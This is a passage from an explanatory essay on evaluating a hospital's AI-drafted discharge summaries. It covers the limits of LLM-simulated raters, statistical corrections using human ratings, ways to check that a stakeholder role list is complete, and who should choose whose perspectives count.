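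In the test most relevant to the hospital, Ma and colleagues had 99 participants and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the same ten questions about discharge summaries. On questions about facts in the text, a model's most common answer for an education group was on average 0.6 to 0.9 steps from the group's own. Two random halves of the same human group differed by about 0.4 steps. On questions about how clear or difficult the summary was, the models were 0.8 to 1.6 steps away, while the human halves differed by 0.4 to 0.7.

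Claude Sonnet 4.5 made two mistakes that would mislead a hospital. When it simulated people with less education, it rated the summaries as less clear than those people did; the people's most common answer was "very clear" for three of the four summaries. It also nearly always answered that it could identify facts such as the diagnosis, whereas 54 to 87 per cent of people said that the summary didn't provide the information or that they didn't know. Real readers can feel sure they have understood a summary and still not know what it tells them to do, and the simulated answers would hide that danger.

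The choice of model made a large difference. On the questions about whether readers could identify such facts, Opus 4.6 matched people's most common answer 83 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 24 per cent. With one summary of each type and 99 readers, the study is too small to rank models reliably, but it shows that a hospital has to test the model it plans to use.

### Why a longer description doesn't help much

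An obvious remedy is to describe the simulated person in more detail. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by measuring separately how well a simulation predicts the average answer to a question and how well it predicts a particular person's departure from that average. In their main dataset, the models' average answers to 133 questions correlated at 0.77 with people's. But with an empty description, the models explained 0.1 per cent of the variation in how individuals departed from the average. Adding demographic details raised this to 2.2 per cent, and adding a full record of the person's earlier survey answers raised it to 4.4 per cent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

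People's changeable moods don't explain the result. In a second dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61 per cent of the variation in how their answers differed from the average was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when a person enjoys jazz but hates coriander. The model captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers captured 58 per cent. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the simulation.

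A hospital doesn't need to predict one patient's answer, but it does need to know how pharmacists differ from carers. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to an international survey of values. Models came close to the overall centre of the real answers but rarely reproduced which groups resembled each other and which differed. The study covers only five countries and four attitudes. If its result also holds for roles, simulated raters would give the hospital a good estimate of the overall centre, for which it doesn't need a role list, but would rarely show correctly how the roles differ.

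Models can also exaggerate the differences between the characters they are assigned. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models, mostly small open-weight ones, and found this in those that followed their characters most faithfully. In free text, the models kept a character's gender and country but dropped age and social class, which matter more for reading a discharge summary. Too little variety is more common, though. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated answers varied less than human ones on 154 of 164 measures. Retraining can restore variety but reduce accuracy. Ahn and colleagues examined a model trained on human answers and found that its spread had risen from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but it had become worse at predicting which people would give which answers.

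### Six simulated roles and 25 lawsuits

These tests mostly concern demographic groups, but *PersonaMatrix* (Berijanian, Orth and colleagues, 2025) simulated roles: a litigator, a law teacher, a journalist, a member of the public handling their own case, an academic and a policy advocate. A language model turned expert-written summaries of 25 US civil rights cases into 300 altered versions, which became progressively shorter, plainer or more like a story. GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each role, from little more than the role's name and a sentence about how such a person uses a summary, and then scored every version.

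The simulated journalist and member of the public preferred plainer language than the lawyers did, and most roles preferred a middle version to either extreme. A judge with no role sometimes chose differently from all of them. Simulating roles is an easy way for a developer to discover that one rubric may not suit everyone.

To check that the differences weren't random, the researchers shuffled the role labels, and the pattern faded as they shuffled more of them. This shows that the labels affected the scores consistently, but a consistent stereotype of journalists would pass the same test. No lawyer, journalist or member of the public judged the versions, and the researchers describe their work as a proof of concept that needs surveys of real users. MAJ-Eval, which built its characters from published research, did compare its scores with those of experts.

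In *DischargeBench* (2026), Jang, Jang and colleagues had language models explain discharge plans to simulated patients with different personalities and levels of education. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of these patients, and on each of five criteria at least 91 per cent of their ratings accepted the portrayal. This suggests that the characters resembled the physicians' idea of patients, but it doesn't replace evidence from patients themselves. Every model taught distrustful patients least successfully, and comprehension scores for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones. That result is worth following up with real people, and Jang and colleagues offer the benchmark as a screening step before human tests.

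### Correcting simulated ratings with human ones

Even a poor simulated rating may contain some information. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues combine many simulated ratings with a limited number of human ones, even when the human raters are the wrong mix of people. Suppose the hospital wants the average clarity score that all its patients would give to summaries from one model. It has ratings from 100 patients, but too few of them are old. The method works like this:

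1. Collect a simulated rating for each case that a person has rated, and for a large set of cases that reflects the hospital's actual patients and summaries.
2. Train a model on the human-rated cases to predict the human rating from the patient's recorded characteristics, the text and the simulated rating. If the simulated ratings are useless, this model can learn to ignore them.
3. Train a second model to give each human-rated case a weight. Cases that are scarcer among the human ratings than in the hospital get more weight, as do cases of a kind that raters often leave unfinished.
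4. Average the predictions over the hospital's actual cases.
5. Find how far the predictions missed the human ratings, take the weighted average of these errors and add it to the result of step 4.

As a formula, the estimate is

θ = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ wⱼ (yⱼ − mⱼ)

The first sum covers the hospital's N actual cases, and the second covers the n cases that people were asked to rate. Here m is the predicted rating, y is the human rating, and w is the weight, which is zero if the person gave no rating. The researchers divide the human ratings into several parts so that no model is checked against ratings it was trained on. They correct each part with models trained on the other parts, then average the results.

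In this invented example, half the hospital's patients are 65 or older, but only 20 of the 100 raters are. Younger patients give an average of 8 and older patients an average of 5, so the true average is 6.5. The raters' plain average is 7.4, because too many of them are younger. The correct weights are 0.625 for each younger rater (50/80) and 2.5 for each older one (50/20). The predictions are always right for younger patients.

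| Predicted score for older patients | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (wrong) | Correct | 7.5 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| 5 (right) | All equal (wrong) | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 7 (wrong) | All equal (wrong) | 7.5 | −0.4 | 7.1 |

In the first row, the predictions are two points too high for 20 people, each with a weight of 2.5. The weighted errors total −100, or −1.0 per rater, which is exactly the correction needed. In the second row, the predictions have no error to correct, so the wrong weights do no damage. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because the estimate fails only when both models are wrong. In practice neither model is perfect, and the formal condition is that the product of their errors shrinks fast enough as the data grow.

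The method also depends on assumptions that more data won't make true. People with the same recorded characteristics must rate the same text alike, on average, whether or not they were in the sample. This would fail if older patients who answer surveys read better than those who don't and the hospital hadn't recorded reading ability. The sample must also contain somebody from every relevant group, because with no older raters, their weight would be 50 divided by zero.

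A small group also makes the margin of error wider. If ratings vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate in the example has a 95 per cent margin of about half a point either way. With only five older raters out of 100, the margin would be about 0.9 points.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how often the method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true average. Across conditions of varying difficulty, they did so 100 per cent of the time on artificial data, 93 per cent on conversations where GPT-5 stood in for the human raters, and 86 per cent on conversations with real human ratings. The corresponding figures for the best rival method were 56, 66 and 40 per cent. Intervals based on simulated ratings alone never contained the true average. GPT-5's simulated ratings had a correlation of only 0.43 with the human ones but were still useful to the method.

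This method is a good way to get more use from a panel's ratings when the hospital compares two models. It estimates an average, so it can't show whether a particular draft is safe to send. It also can't represent a role if the hospital has no ratings from people in that role.

### Whether to simulate people at all

Supporters of simulation can point out that developers who don't simulate a perspective usually consult nobody who holds it. Few of the developers whom Kallina and colleagues surveyed had involved the public. Most drafts will never reach a patient panel, but a simulated patient can read all of them in one night. It can also read material that might distress a real patient. For example, a hospital could use one to check summaries about terminal cancer for cruel phrasing before any patient sees them. Simulation may also help when the hospital can't consult someone, such as a brother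 whose illness appears in a patient's record. A prompt that makes staff think about him gives him more attention than he had before. Wang and colleagues accept simulation in some cases like these, including pilot studies and studies whose material would distress participants.

One argument against replacing people with simulated raters begins with the long history of others speaking for disabled people. Carers and relatives of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment while many autistic people wanted less stigma and better accommodation. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people to learn about blindness, and got results that didn't match how blind people act. Simulation repeats this practice at almost no cost, which is part of the danger, because paying 30 real patients looks wasteful to a manager who can simulate a thousand in a morning. A thousand simulated answers can also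 make a trivial difference look statistically certain.

Better models would weaken the complaint about accuracy, but simulated raters would still lack the independence of real people. A real carer can reject the question, ask for a different document or tell a newspaper what the hospital is doing, while a simulated carer can do these things only if the hospital wants it to. When a panel serves as an authority, and not just as a source of evidence, it needs its members' own consent, which can't be obtained by predicting their votes.

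The critics are right, on both the evidence and the principle, that simulated raters shouldn't replace people. But the supporters are right that simulating a group's views can be better than leaving them out, provided the simulation isn't the reason the group wasn't consulted. The hospital can guard against that by fixing the number of real participants and their budget before it runs any simulation. It should also treat a simulated rater's objections as more useful than its approval. If a simulated interpreter objects to an abbreviation, someone can check the objection in a minute, but a lack of objections is very weak evidence that real interpreters would have none, because simulated raters are worst at reproducing uncommon views.

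### A rule for the discharge summaries

The hospital should use real people whenever a role has authority or the question is what people in the role understand, want or fear. A model can take over a routine check, such as whether a draft names every stopped drug, if the answer is in the text or the record and the model has passed a test comparing it with people in the role.

The size of each group depends on what the hospital needs to learn from it. If a problem affects one person in ten, a group of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including someone affected. If it affects one in five, 14 people are enough. To estimate an average score to within half a point, when scores have a standard deviation of 2, the hospital needs about 62 people. Asking a few people to rate more drafts doesn't replace recruiting more people, because it reveals more about the same few. These calculations suggest the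 following rounded numbers, which the hospital should revise once it knows how much its own raters vary.

| Role | Real people | What a model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in general | 60, with a test of what they understood | Suggest passages to test |
| Patients with limited English | 30, with interpreters | Suggest passages to test |
| Family carers | 30 | Raise objections for staff to check |
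| Relatives named in the record | 30 hospital visitors, asked how they would feel | Check each draft against the rule on naming relatives |
| Community pharmacist, care home nurse, interpreter | 14 of each | Check every draft for faults these people have listed |
| Hospital doctor, family doctor, ward nurse | 14 of each | Score routine drafts, using judges fitted to their past ratings |

Patients with advanced dementia still need an independent proxy, and a simulated rater shouldn't be that proxy.

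This adds up to 234 people, or about 234 hours if each gives an hour. In the same time, physicians who take ten minutes per summary could score about 1,400 summaries by hand. Spending 234 hours is reasonable for a judge that will score many thousands. A hospital that can't manage this should first cut the groups of doctors and nurses, whose views it already hears every day.

Before a model scores drafts on behalf of a role, it should pass two tests. On 30 drafts that people in the role have rated, it should predict their scores better than the other roles' average score does. Otherwise, including a simulated pharmacist, for example, doesn't add a pharmacist's perspective. The hospital should also plant a serious fault in another 30 drafts, such as failing to mention that a drug was stopped. If the model catches all 30, it probably misses fewer than one in ten such faults. That is good enough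 for a first screen, but not for removing the pharmacist's right to block a draft.

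## Checking whether the list covers enough

The hospital now has a role list and a plan for hearing from 234 people. Before it relies on their ratings, it should check whether the list leaves out anyone who matters and whether the roles on it make any difference. A list's coverage is the share of the roles it should include that it does include. The hospital can count the roles it has, but it has no complete list of the roles it should have, so it can't measure coverage directly. It needs several indirect tests, because a bad list can pass any one of them.

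### Recall against a reference list

The simplest test compares the results of a search for roles with a reference list from another source. The hospital could make one from the people it meets when it follows summaries to patients' homes, adding roles from complaints and incident reports. Recall is the share of that list that a search finds:

recall = reference roles found / all reference roles

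The result of a single search depends partly on luck. The hospital should repeat the search, either with a language model or by referral from different starting people, and calculate recall for each role:

recall for a role = searches that find it / all searches

In this invented example, the reference list has ten roles and the hospital runs 20 searches.

| Reference roles | Searches that find each role | Recall for each role |
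|---|---|---|
| Patient, family doctor, ward nurse, community pharmacist, family carer | 20 | 100% |
| Care home nurse, interpreter, school nurse | 10 | 50% |
| Receptionist at the family practice, relatives named in the record | 0 | 0% |

Average recall is 65 per cent, but it varies widely between roles. If every role had a recall of 65 per cent, five searches would almost certainly miss no more than one. Here, 20 searches together find eight roles but miss the receptionist and the relatives, so the hospital will need another method to reach them.

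A role that appears in none of the 20 searches may still have some chance of turning up. If that chance were 14 per cent in each search, the role would be missing from all 20 about one time in 20. As a rough rule, if a role never appears in n searches, its true recall is probably below 3/n.

The length of a list is a poor measure of its recall. When Ofsa and Topcu tested ChatGPT-3.5, its answers averaged 11.8 entries but included only about seven of the 12 roles on the reference list.

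A hospital without a reference list can test its search by leaving roles it already knows, such as the interpreter and the care home nurse, out of the starting list. If the search doesn't find them, it is clearly inadequate. Software testers have long done something similar. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, describe how an engineer named Mills planted artificial defects in programs and counted how many the testers caught. They also report the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. Hidden roles have the same weakness, since somebody has already thought of them, so a search that finds them may still miss harder cases.

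Recall also can't reveal a role missing from the reference list. According to Shape of Code, even the list Lim reconstructed for StakeNet lacked some roles her searches had found.

### Estimating the roles on neither list

Biologists can estimate how many fish they haven't caught by marking the ones they catch, putting them back and later catching some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of roles.

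Suppose two teams draw up lists without consulting each other. The first team lists 14 roles and the second lists 12, and eight roles are on both lists, so together they have 18. The second team found eight of the first team's 14 roles, or 57 per cent. If it was equally likely to find any role, its 12 roles are also about 57 per cent of the total, which would be 21. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for small numbers:

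N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (15 × 13) / 9 − 1 ≈ 20.7

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared roles. The estimate is again about 21, so roughly three roles are on neither list and coverage is about 87 per cent. With lists this short, the 95 per cent margin is nearly five roles either way, so the teams may have missed anywhere from zero to seven roles.

The result also depends on what counts as the same role. If one team wrote "nurse" and the other "ward nurse", someone has to decide whether they match. With seven shared roles instead of eight, the estimate rises to 23.4 roles, with more than four missing from both lists. Two people should match the lists separately and then compare their decisions.

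The method can be very accurate when different organisations compile the lists for different reasons. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, tested it on deaths from work injuries in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate, which relies on employers' reports, had recorded 171 deaths, and the mortality register, which relies on death certificates, had recorded 141. Because 98 deaths were in both, the two sources contained 214 in total, and the formula gave an estimate of 246. When the researchers added records from the welfare administration and private insurers, they found another 32 deaths, which brought the total to the estimated 246.

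Some of that precision was luck. Pairing the inspectorate with the welfare administration gave an estimate of 265, and the four registers together may also have missed some deaths. But both estimates were much closer to the final count than the inspectorate's own count of 171.

### Why the second list should come from outsiders

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a role more likely to be on the other. Two lists from the same hospital will usually break this assumption, because their authors know the same people. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem in disease records. The doctors who code diagnoses in a French hospital database often also report cases to the other registers, so a case they overlook may be missing from all of them. This inflates the overlap, so the estimate is too low.

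Suppose 30 roles have a stake in the summaries, but hospital staff would only ever think of 21 of them. If two teams of staff list 14 and 12 of those 21 at random, their lists will have about eight roles in common, as in the example above. The resulting estimate of 21 is correct for the roles that staff can think of, but it leaves out the other nine. Capture-recapture can therefore detect omissions that happen by chance, but it can hardly detect a systematic omission that both lists share.

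If the second list instead came from outsiders who were equally likely to think of any of the 30 roles, only five or six of its 12 roles would also be on the staff's list of 14. The estimate would be about 27 with six shared roles and 31.5 with five, much closer to the true total of 30. This works as long as one of the two lists is free of the blind spot. The hospital could ask a carers' association, a group of community pharmacists or a patients' organisation to write the second list before seeing the first.

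Outsiders may instead overlook the roles that staff notice. If the staff mostly list hospital jobs and the outsiders mostly list people in the community, the lists might share a single role, and the formula would give an implausibly high total of about 97. An unusually high estimate is a reason to compare the two lists. A third list from another source helps, because you can't tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other. The French review strongly recommends at least three for this reason.

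The hospital's estimate will probably be too low even when nobody shares a blind spot, because some roles are easier to think of than others. Briand and colleagues measured this effect on eight requirements documents with a known number of defects. NASA software professionals had each looked for defects alone, and the researchers treated each person's findings as one capture. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough. With four or five, a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others typically missed the true number by 5 to 16 per cent. Most estimates were too low.

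The error doesn't always go in that direction. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used students' requirements documents with naturally occurring defects and got estimates that were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. Its results still supported using the estimates to decide whether a document needed another inspection. Similarly, the hospital should treat an estimate of three missing roles as a reason to keep looking, not as a reliable count.

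*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers some support for the earlier advice to use language models from different developers. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI searched for defects that researchers had planted in a set of instructions. Each developer's model missed different defects, but together they found them all. However, the researchers already knew what the defects were, and the models could find them in the text. All three models may still overlook a receptionist whose work nobody has written about.

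### When to stop looking

The hospital planned to keep asking for referrals until it heard of no new roles, a point that interviewers call saturation. This rule is sensible but easy to apply too early. If each further interview still has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a new role, the chance that five in a row reveal none is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so five such interviews are weak evidence that the search is complete. It would take 29 in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

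Saturation also depends on who the hospital interviews. Ten hospital doctors will soon start to repeat one another, even if none of them has seen the difficulties an interpreter faces or a medicine round in a care home. It also depends on how much detail the interviewer records. A list with a single entry for nurses will stop growing sooner than one that separates ward nurses from care home nurses.

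A hospital can't keep interviewing each kind of person until 29 interviews have added nothing. It could instead stop when five in a row have added nothing in each of three separate groups, such as hospital staff, people who handle summaries elsewhere, and patients with their carers. It can then apply capture-recapture to the groups' lists to estimate the total number of roles, and resume interviewing if the estimate exceeds the number found by more than one or two. An unnecessary interview takes an hour, but stopping too early may have much worse consequences, which is why Briand and colleagues consider an underestimate more harmful than an overestimate.

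The hospital shouldn't set a target such as 20 roles. Briand and colleagues warn that inspectors who must find a minimum number of defects may be tempted to find just enough to pass. A team could quickly reach 20 roles by splitting surgeons by specialty.

### Removing one role at a time

To check whether a role's ratings matter, the hospital can calculate the results again without that role, divide its weight among the others in proportion to their own, and see whether the ranking changes. If role i has weight wᵢ and gives a score of sᵢ, the mean without role j is

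mean without j = (sum of wᵢsᵢ over the other roles) / (1 − wⱼ)

The table applies this to summaries A and B, which four equally weighted roles scored in the earlier example. It also shows the result under the worst-off rule, which compares the lowest scores.

| Role removed | Mean for A | Mean for B | Winner by mean | Winner by worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.5 | A | B |
| Hospital doctor | 6.3 | 6.3 | Tie | B |
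| Family doctor | 6.7 | 6.3 | A | B |
| Community pharmacist | 6.7 | 6.7 | Tie | B |
| Patients with limited English | 8.3 | 6.7 | A | A |

The patients don't affect the winner under the mean, but they alone decide it under the worst-off rule. The result of a removal test therefore depends on both the role list and the aggregation rule, and the hospital should repeat the test whenever either changes.

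Removing roles one at a time can miss an effect that two roles share. Removing either the hospital doctor or the pharmacist leaves the mean scores tied, but if both are removed, B wins by 6.5 to 5.5. When two roles nearly always agree, each may look unnecessary because the other is still there, so the hospital should also try removing closely matched roles together.

A ranking may also change just because fewer people are left. To check for this, the hospital can remove 14 raters at random instead of the pharmacists, and repeat this a thousand times. If random removals change the ranking in only 1 per cent of the trials, a change after removing the pharmacists is good evidence that the loss of their perspective caused it, but it isn't if random removals change the ranking in 30 per cent.

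A role may be worth keeping even if it never changes the ranking. Pharmacists might score two drafting models almost equally and still catch the one draft in 200 that leaves out a stopped drug. The people in a role may also agree with everyone else about this year's models but be the only ones to object to next year's. The test can justify giving a role more weight or a veto, but it is a poor reason to remove a role.

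### Comparing the evaluator with each group

The hospital's LLM judge will produce most of the scores, so the hospital also needs to know whose ratings those scores match. It can ask people in each role to mark a sample of drafts as acceptable or not, then calculate how often the judge gives the same answer:

gap = agreement with group 1 − agreement with group 2

Suppose the judge agrees with hospital doctors on 85 per cent of 200 ratings and with patients with limited English on 70 per cent of 60. The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

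√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 60) ≈ 0.064

The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 2 to 28 points. With only 30 ratings from patients, it would run from −2 to 32, and the hospital couldn't rule out a gap of zero. It should publish the interval and the number of ratings beside every gap, because "15 points" alone would look the same in both cases.

Even these intervals are too narrow if each person rates several drafts, since a strict patient will be strict about all of them. Sixty ratings from 12 people contain less information than 60 ratings from 60 people. A simple remedy is to draw people at random from the sample, with replacement, keeping each person's ratings together, then recalculate the gap and repeat many times. The spread of the gaps shows the uncertainty. If the sample has the wrong mix of patients, the method of Guerdan and colleagues can also correct a group's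 average rating.

A gap doesn't necessarily mean that the judge favours doctors. Suppose two doctors agree with each other 90 per cent of the time, but two patients agree only 72 per cent of the time. The judge's agreement with doctors is then five points below the doctors' own, while its agreement with patients is only two points below theirs, so it matches a patient about as well as another patient does. The hospital should report both figures and check whether the patients disagree because it has treated two groups as one.

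The direction of the disagreements also matters. Suppose the judge and the patients differ on 18 of the 60 ratings. If the judge rejected drafts that the patients could follow, a doctor has some extra editing to do. It's more serious if the judge accepted drafts that the patients couldn't follow, because someone may go home with instructions they don't understand.

This test doesn't work for a group that has supplied no ratings. A report that lists small gaps for six groups should therefore also list the roles that couldn't be tested, such as the relatives mentioned in a record.

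### Whether a large group gets anything it asked for

The hospital's panel may also propose 60 criteria for the judge's rubric when there is room for only ten, and the ten most popular could all come from the same people. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced a test for this. If n people choose k items, a group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve one. A selection fails the test if everyone in such a group approves of the same item but none of them approves of anything selected. A selection that passes provides justified representation.

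Suppose 12 people choose three criteria, so that a group of four deserves one.

| People | Criteria they approve of |
|---|---|
| Seven doctors and nurses | Correct dates; complete test results; a clear diagnosis |
| Five patients and carers | Plain instructions |

If the hospital takes the three criteria with the most votes, the doctors and nurses get all three, with seven votes each. The selection fails because the five patients and carers get nothing, although they agree with one another and there are more than four of them. Replacing any one of the three with the criterion of plain instructions would fix it.

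Aziz and colleagues proved that at least one selection always passes, and that a simple procedure finds one. The hospital picks the criterion with the most votes, sets aside everyone who approved of it, and repeats the count among the rest. In this example, it would pick one of the staff's criteria, then plain instructions, and could fill the last place with any remaining criterion.

The test is easy to pass because, as *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) points out, it treats a group as represented once a single member is. If two of the five patients also approved of correct dates, only three would be unrepresented, and the original selection would pass. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes another weakness. When there are seven places, two very popular opinions may be enough to pass the test, so the other five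 places could go to any opinions. A stricter version requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of people.

Small roles get no protection. With 234 people choosing ten criteria, a group needs 24 members to be entitled to one, and the hospital plans to recruit only 14 interpreters. The interpreters would qualify only if enough others, perhaps the patients they interpret for, made the same request, or if the rubric had 17 criteria. If they know of a danger that nobody else does, they need a reserved place or a right to block.

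*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this test to deliberative polls. In these polls, members of the public discuss a policy in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts, which has time to answer only a few. The paper examined 12 sessions, eight on reforming American democracy and four from forums that Meta held about AI, to see whether the questions that moderators chose represented the participants.

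Nobody had voted on the questions, so the researchers estimated each person's interest in a question from how closely its meaning resembled that of the question they had proposed. They then looked for the largest group left out, meaning people who all had more interest in one alternative question than any of them had in anything the moderator chose. The score compares the size of this group with the size that deserves a question:

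α = size of the largest group left out / (n/k)

Lower is better, and a score above 1 is a failure. In the rubric example, the three criteria with the most votes would score 5/4, or 1.25.

The moderators' choices failed in six of the 12 sessions. The worst score was 2.23, in a session with 293 people and 11 questions, where the moderators left out a group of about 60 although 27 people would have been enough to deserve a question. Questions drawn at random did worse on average than the moderators' choices in nine sessions and better in the other three. GPT-4o also wrote sets of questions summarising the participants' own. Their average score was better than the moderators' score in ten sessions, but in three sessions it was still above 1. When a computer searched for the best selection of participants' questions, the scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.53.

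These results show that competent moderators can overlook a sizeable group without anyone noticing. The exact scores are less trustworthy, because similar wording is only a rough sign of what a person wants to know, and the researchers couldn't go back and ask. The computer's selections also had an advantage because the researchers used the same measure to score them as the computer had used to choose them, although the selections did similarly well when similarity was measured with other models. A hospital can avoid the guesswork by asking its panel members which criteria they approve of.

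Justified representation protects only people who take part. A rubric could satisfy every version of the test and still ignore a receptionist, for example, if nobody invited her to take part.

### Which verdicts a role has changed

A critic could accept all of these results and still call the list a token gesture. The hospital might find every role, recruit enough people, publish the gaps and then do what it had always intended. Answering the critic requires evidence that particular roles changed particular decisions.

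People can take part in a public consultation without having their views reflected in the result. Canada's government used language models, with some human review, to process more than 64,600 responses about its AI strategy. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared 5,253 sets of answers on two topics with the official six-sentence summary of each. It measured how close each person's text was in meaning to the nearest sentence of the summary. On average, the official summaries scored 8 to 9 per cent lower on this measure than six responses drawn at random.

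Mahajan classes about 16 per cent of the participants as excluded, but that figure follows largely from his definition. He counts anyone more than one standard deviation below the average, which would include about 16 per cent of any bell-shaped distribution. The makeup of the excluded group is much more informative. It included 79 per cent of the participants who criticised how schools use technology and 88 per cent of those who distrusted technology and its oversight, but none of those who wrote about skills for the digital economy.

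Random responses may have had an unfair advantage because, unlike an official summary, they share the informal style of the other responses. That wouldn't explain such a large difference between critics and supporters, although some critics may have rejected the question instead of answering it. The study also measures only whether a view appears in a summary, and a minister can still ignore a criticism that appears there.

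The hospital can measure influence more directly, because it can calculate each verdict with and without a role. It should count only the drafts on which the role disagreed with the verdict that the others would have reached, since a role that agrees has nothing to change:

influence = verdicts that changed because of the role / verdicts on which it disagreed

It should then check whether the change was still in the document the patient received. The figures in this table are invented and cover 400 drafts.

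| Role | Drafts on which it disagreed | Verdicts that changed | Changes that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctor | 30 | 18 (60%) | 18 |
| Community pharmacist | 40 | 22 (55%) | 6 |
| Patients with limited English | 90 | 3 (3%) | 3 |

The pharmacists have a lot of influence over the scores, but hospital doctors reversed 16 of the 22 changes when they edited the drafts. A removal test would have missed this because it only measures effects on the scores. The patients disagreed most often but changed almost nothing. Either their weight is too small or the rubric has no criterion that reflects their objections.

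More influence isn't always better. The doctors were right to reverse a change if the pharmacists were wrong about the dose, so someone has to read the 16 cases to check. But if the hospital has promised a panel authority over a question, it has to explain every reversal.

These figures don't show early influence. If a pharmacist persuades the hospital on the first day to require a list of stopped drugs, the judge will enforce that rule from then on, and the pharmacist will have little left to disagree with. So the hospital should also record each change to the rubric, who asked for it, and which requests it refused and why. If patients with limited English have changed three verdicts out of 90 and nothing in the rubric, the hospital has consulted them but can't claim that its judge represents them.

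## Who should decide whose perspectives count

So far "the hospital" has made every decision about its judge. In practice, that means a few people with the authority to sign for it. Their choices can settle a result before anyone rates a draft. In the earlier comparison of two discharge summaries, the plainer version won only if patients with limited English had more than 36 per cent of the weight. A committee of doctors might in good faith give them 25 per cent and a patients' organisation 40, so whoever appoints the committee has a good chance of determining which summary wins.

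### Seven candidates

The developer of an evaluator knows best what its training or prompt can change, and can carry out a decision immediately. If the evaluator does harm, people know whom to blame. But the developer profits more from some answers than from others, and a company that sells to 200 hospitals will prefer one role list for all of them. Peter and Devlin (2025) point out in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic itself has acknowledged the "outsized role" of developers in choosing its models' principles.

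The institution that uses the evaluator is closer to the consequences. A hospital's staff know its patients and how its wards work, and the hospital will have to answer for a summary that leads to an overdose. But the institution would be deciding who may criticise its own work. Inside most organisations, the decision also falls to developers, executives and lawyers, as the survey of AI developers by Kallina and colleagues showed.

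Domain experts, such as doctors and pharmacists, know which faults are dangerous and can lose their licences for ignoring them, which is a strong reason to let them decide what counts as a medical error. But medical training doesn't settle whether a family doctor's wish for a full history outweighs a brother's wish for privacy, so their expertise is only a weak reason to let them decide that.

Users find faults that nobody predicted because they work with a system every day. But the users of the drafting software are hospital doctors, and a draft that saves them five minutes may add ten minutes to the pharmacist's work. If only users decided, nobody would count that extra work.

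Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for giving a say to the communities a system affects. In *Position*, they propose a "Right to AI" and compare AI to a city's infrastructure, which residents should help to govern even though engineers build it. They give four reasons. Decisions that affect the public need the public's input to be legitimate. Models that generalise from large datasets can miss the values of minorities. A few companies that filter everyone's information could narrow what people come to believe. And the public produced much of the data. All four reasons apply to patients, whose records go into every draft. However, a community rarely has a membership list or an agreed spokesperson. The people who claim to speak for it are often the best organised, and they may disagree with members who don't take part.

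A randomly selected panel avoids that problem because nobody can campaign for a seat. Its members have time to hear evidence, and they don't need to please a manager or win an election, which also means nobody can remove them for deciding badly. A random draw may also include few people with a lot at stake, and the organisers still choose the agenda, the briefing papers and the experts who speak.

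A legislature or regulator already has authority that most people accept. It can compel a developer to comply, protect a small group by law and set the same minimum for every hospital. However, it works slowly and in general terms, and few legislators will have a view on details such as whether interpreters should rate discharge summaries. Its power also ends at the border, while the same language model may serve people in a hundred countries.

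The arguments for these candidates mostly concern different decisions. For example, a pharmacist's knowledge of drugs and a parliament's power to protect privacy are conflicting reasons for authority only if one body must decide everything.

### Choosing the choosers

Suppose the medical committee, a carers' association and the city council each offer to write the hospital's role list. The hospital could hold a vote to choose between them. If the 900 staff vote, the medical committee will probably win. If recent patients vote, the carers' association has a better chance, and if all residents vote, the council does. Someone must therefore decide who votes, and that person faces the same problem the hospital started with. A vote on who should vote would also need someone to choose its voters.

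Asking who should decide whose perspectives count leads to a regress. It has no purely democratic solution, because a vote needs a set of voters before it can begin. Countries face the same problem. Most started with a border and an electorate that nobody had voted on, and later generations argued about who else to admit.

The regress matters only where different choosers would choose differently. The hospital can find out how often that happens by asking each of the three bodies to write its own list. If they name 20 roles in total and 13 are on every list, the choice of chooser affects only the other seven, and the hospital can limit the argument to those. It should still search for roles that all three bodies missed.

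There are four main proposals for ending the regress.

One option is to include people by default. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyone who uses AI or lives with its consequences should have a say in how it is conceived, trained and used. Anyone who wants to exclude a role then has to give a reason. The main attraction of this approach is that it puts the burden of justification on people with power. But someone still has to judge the reasons, and if 60 roles had equal votes, the patients with most at stake would have little influence. The default therefore works better for deciding who gets a hearing than for deciding who gets a vote.

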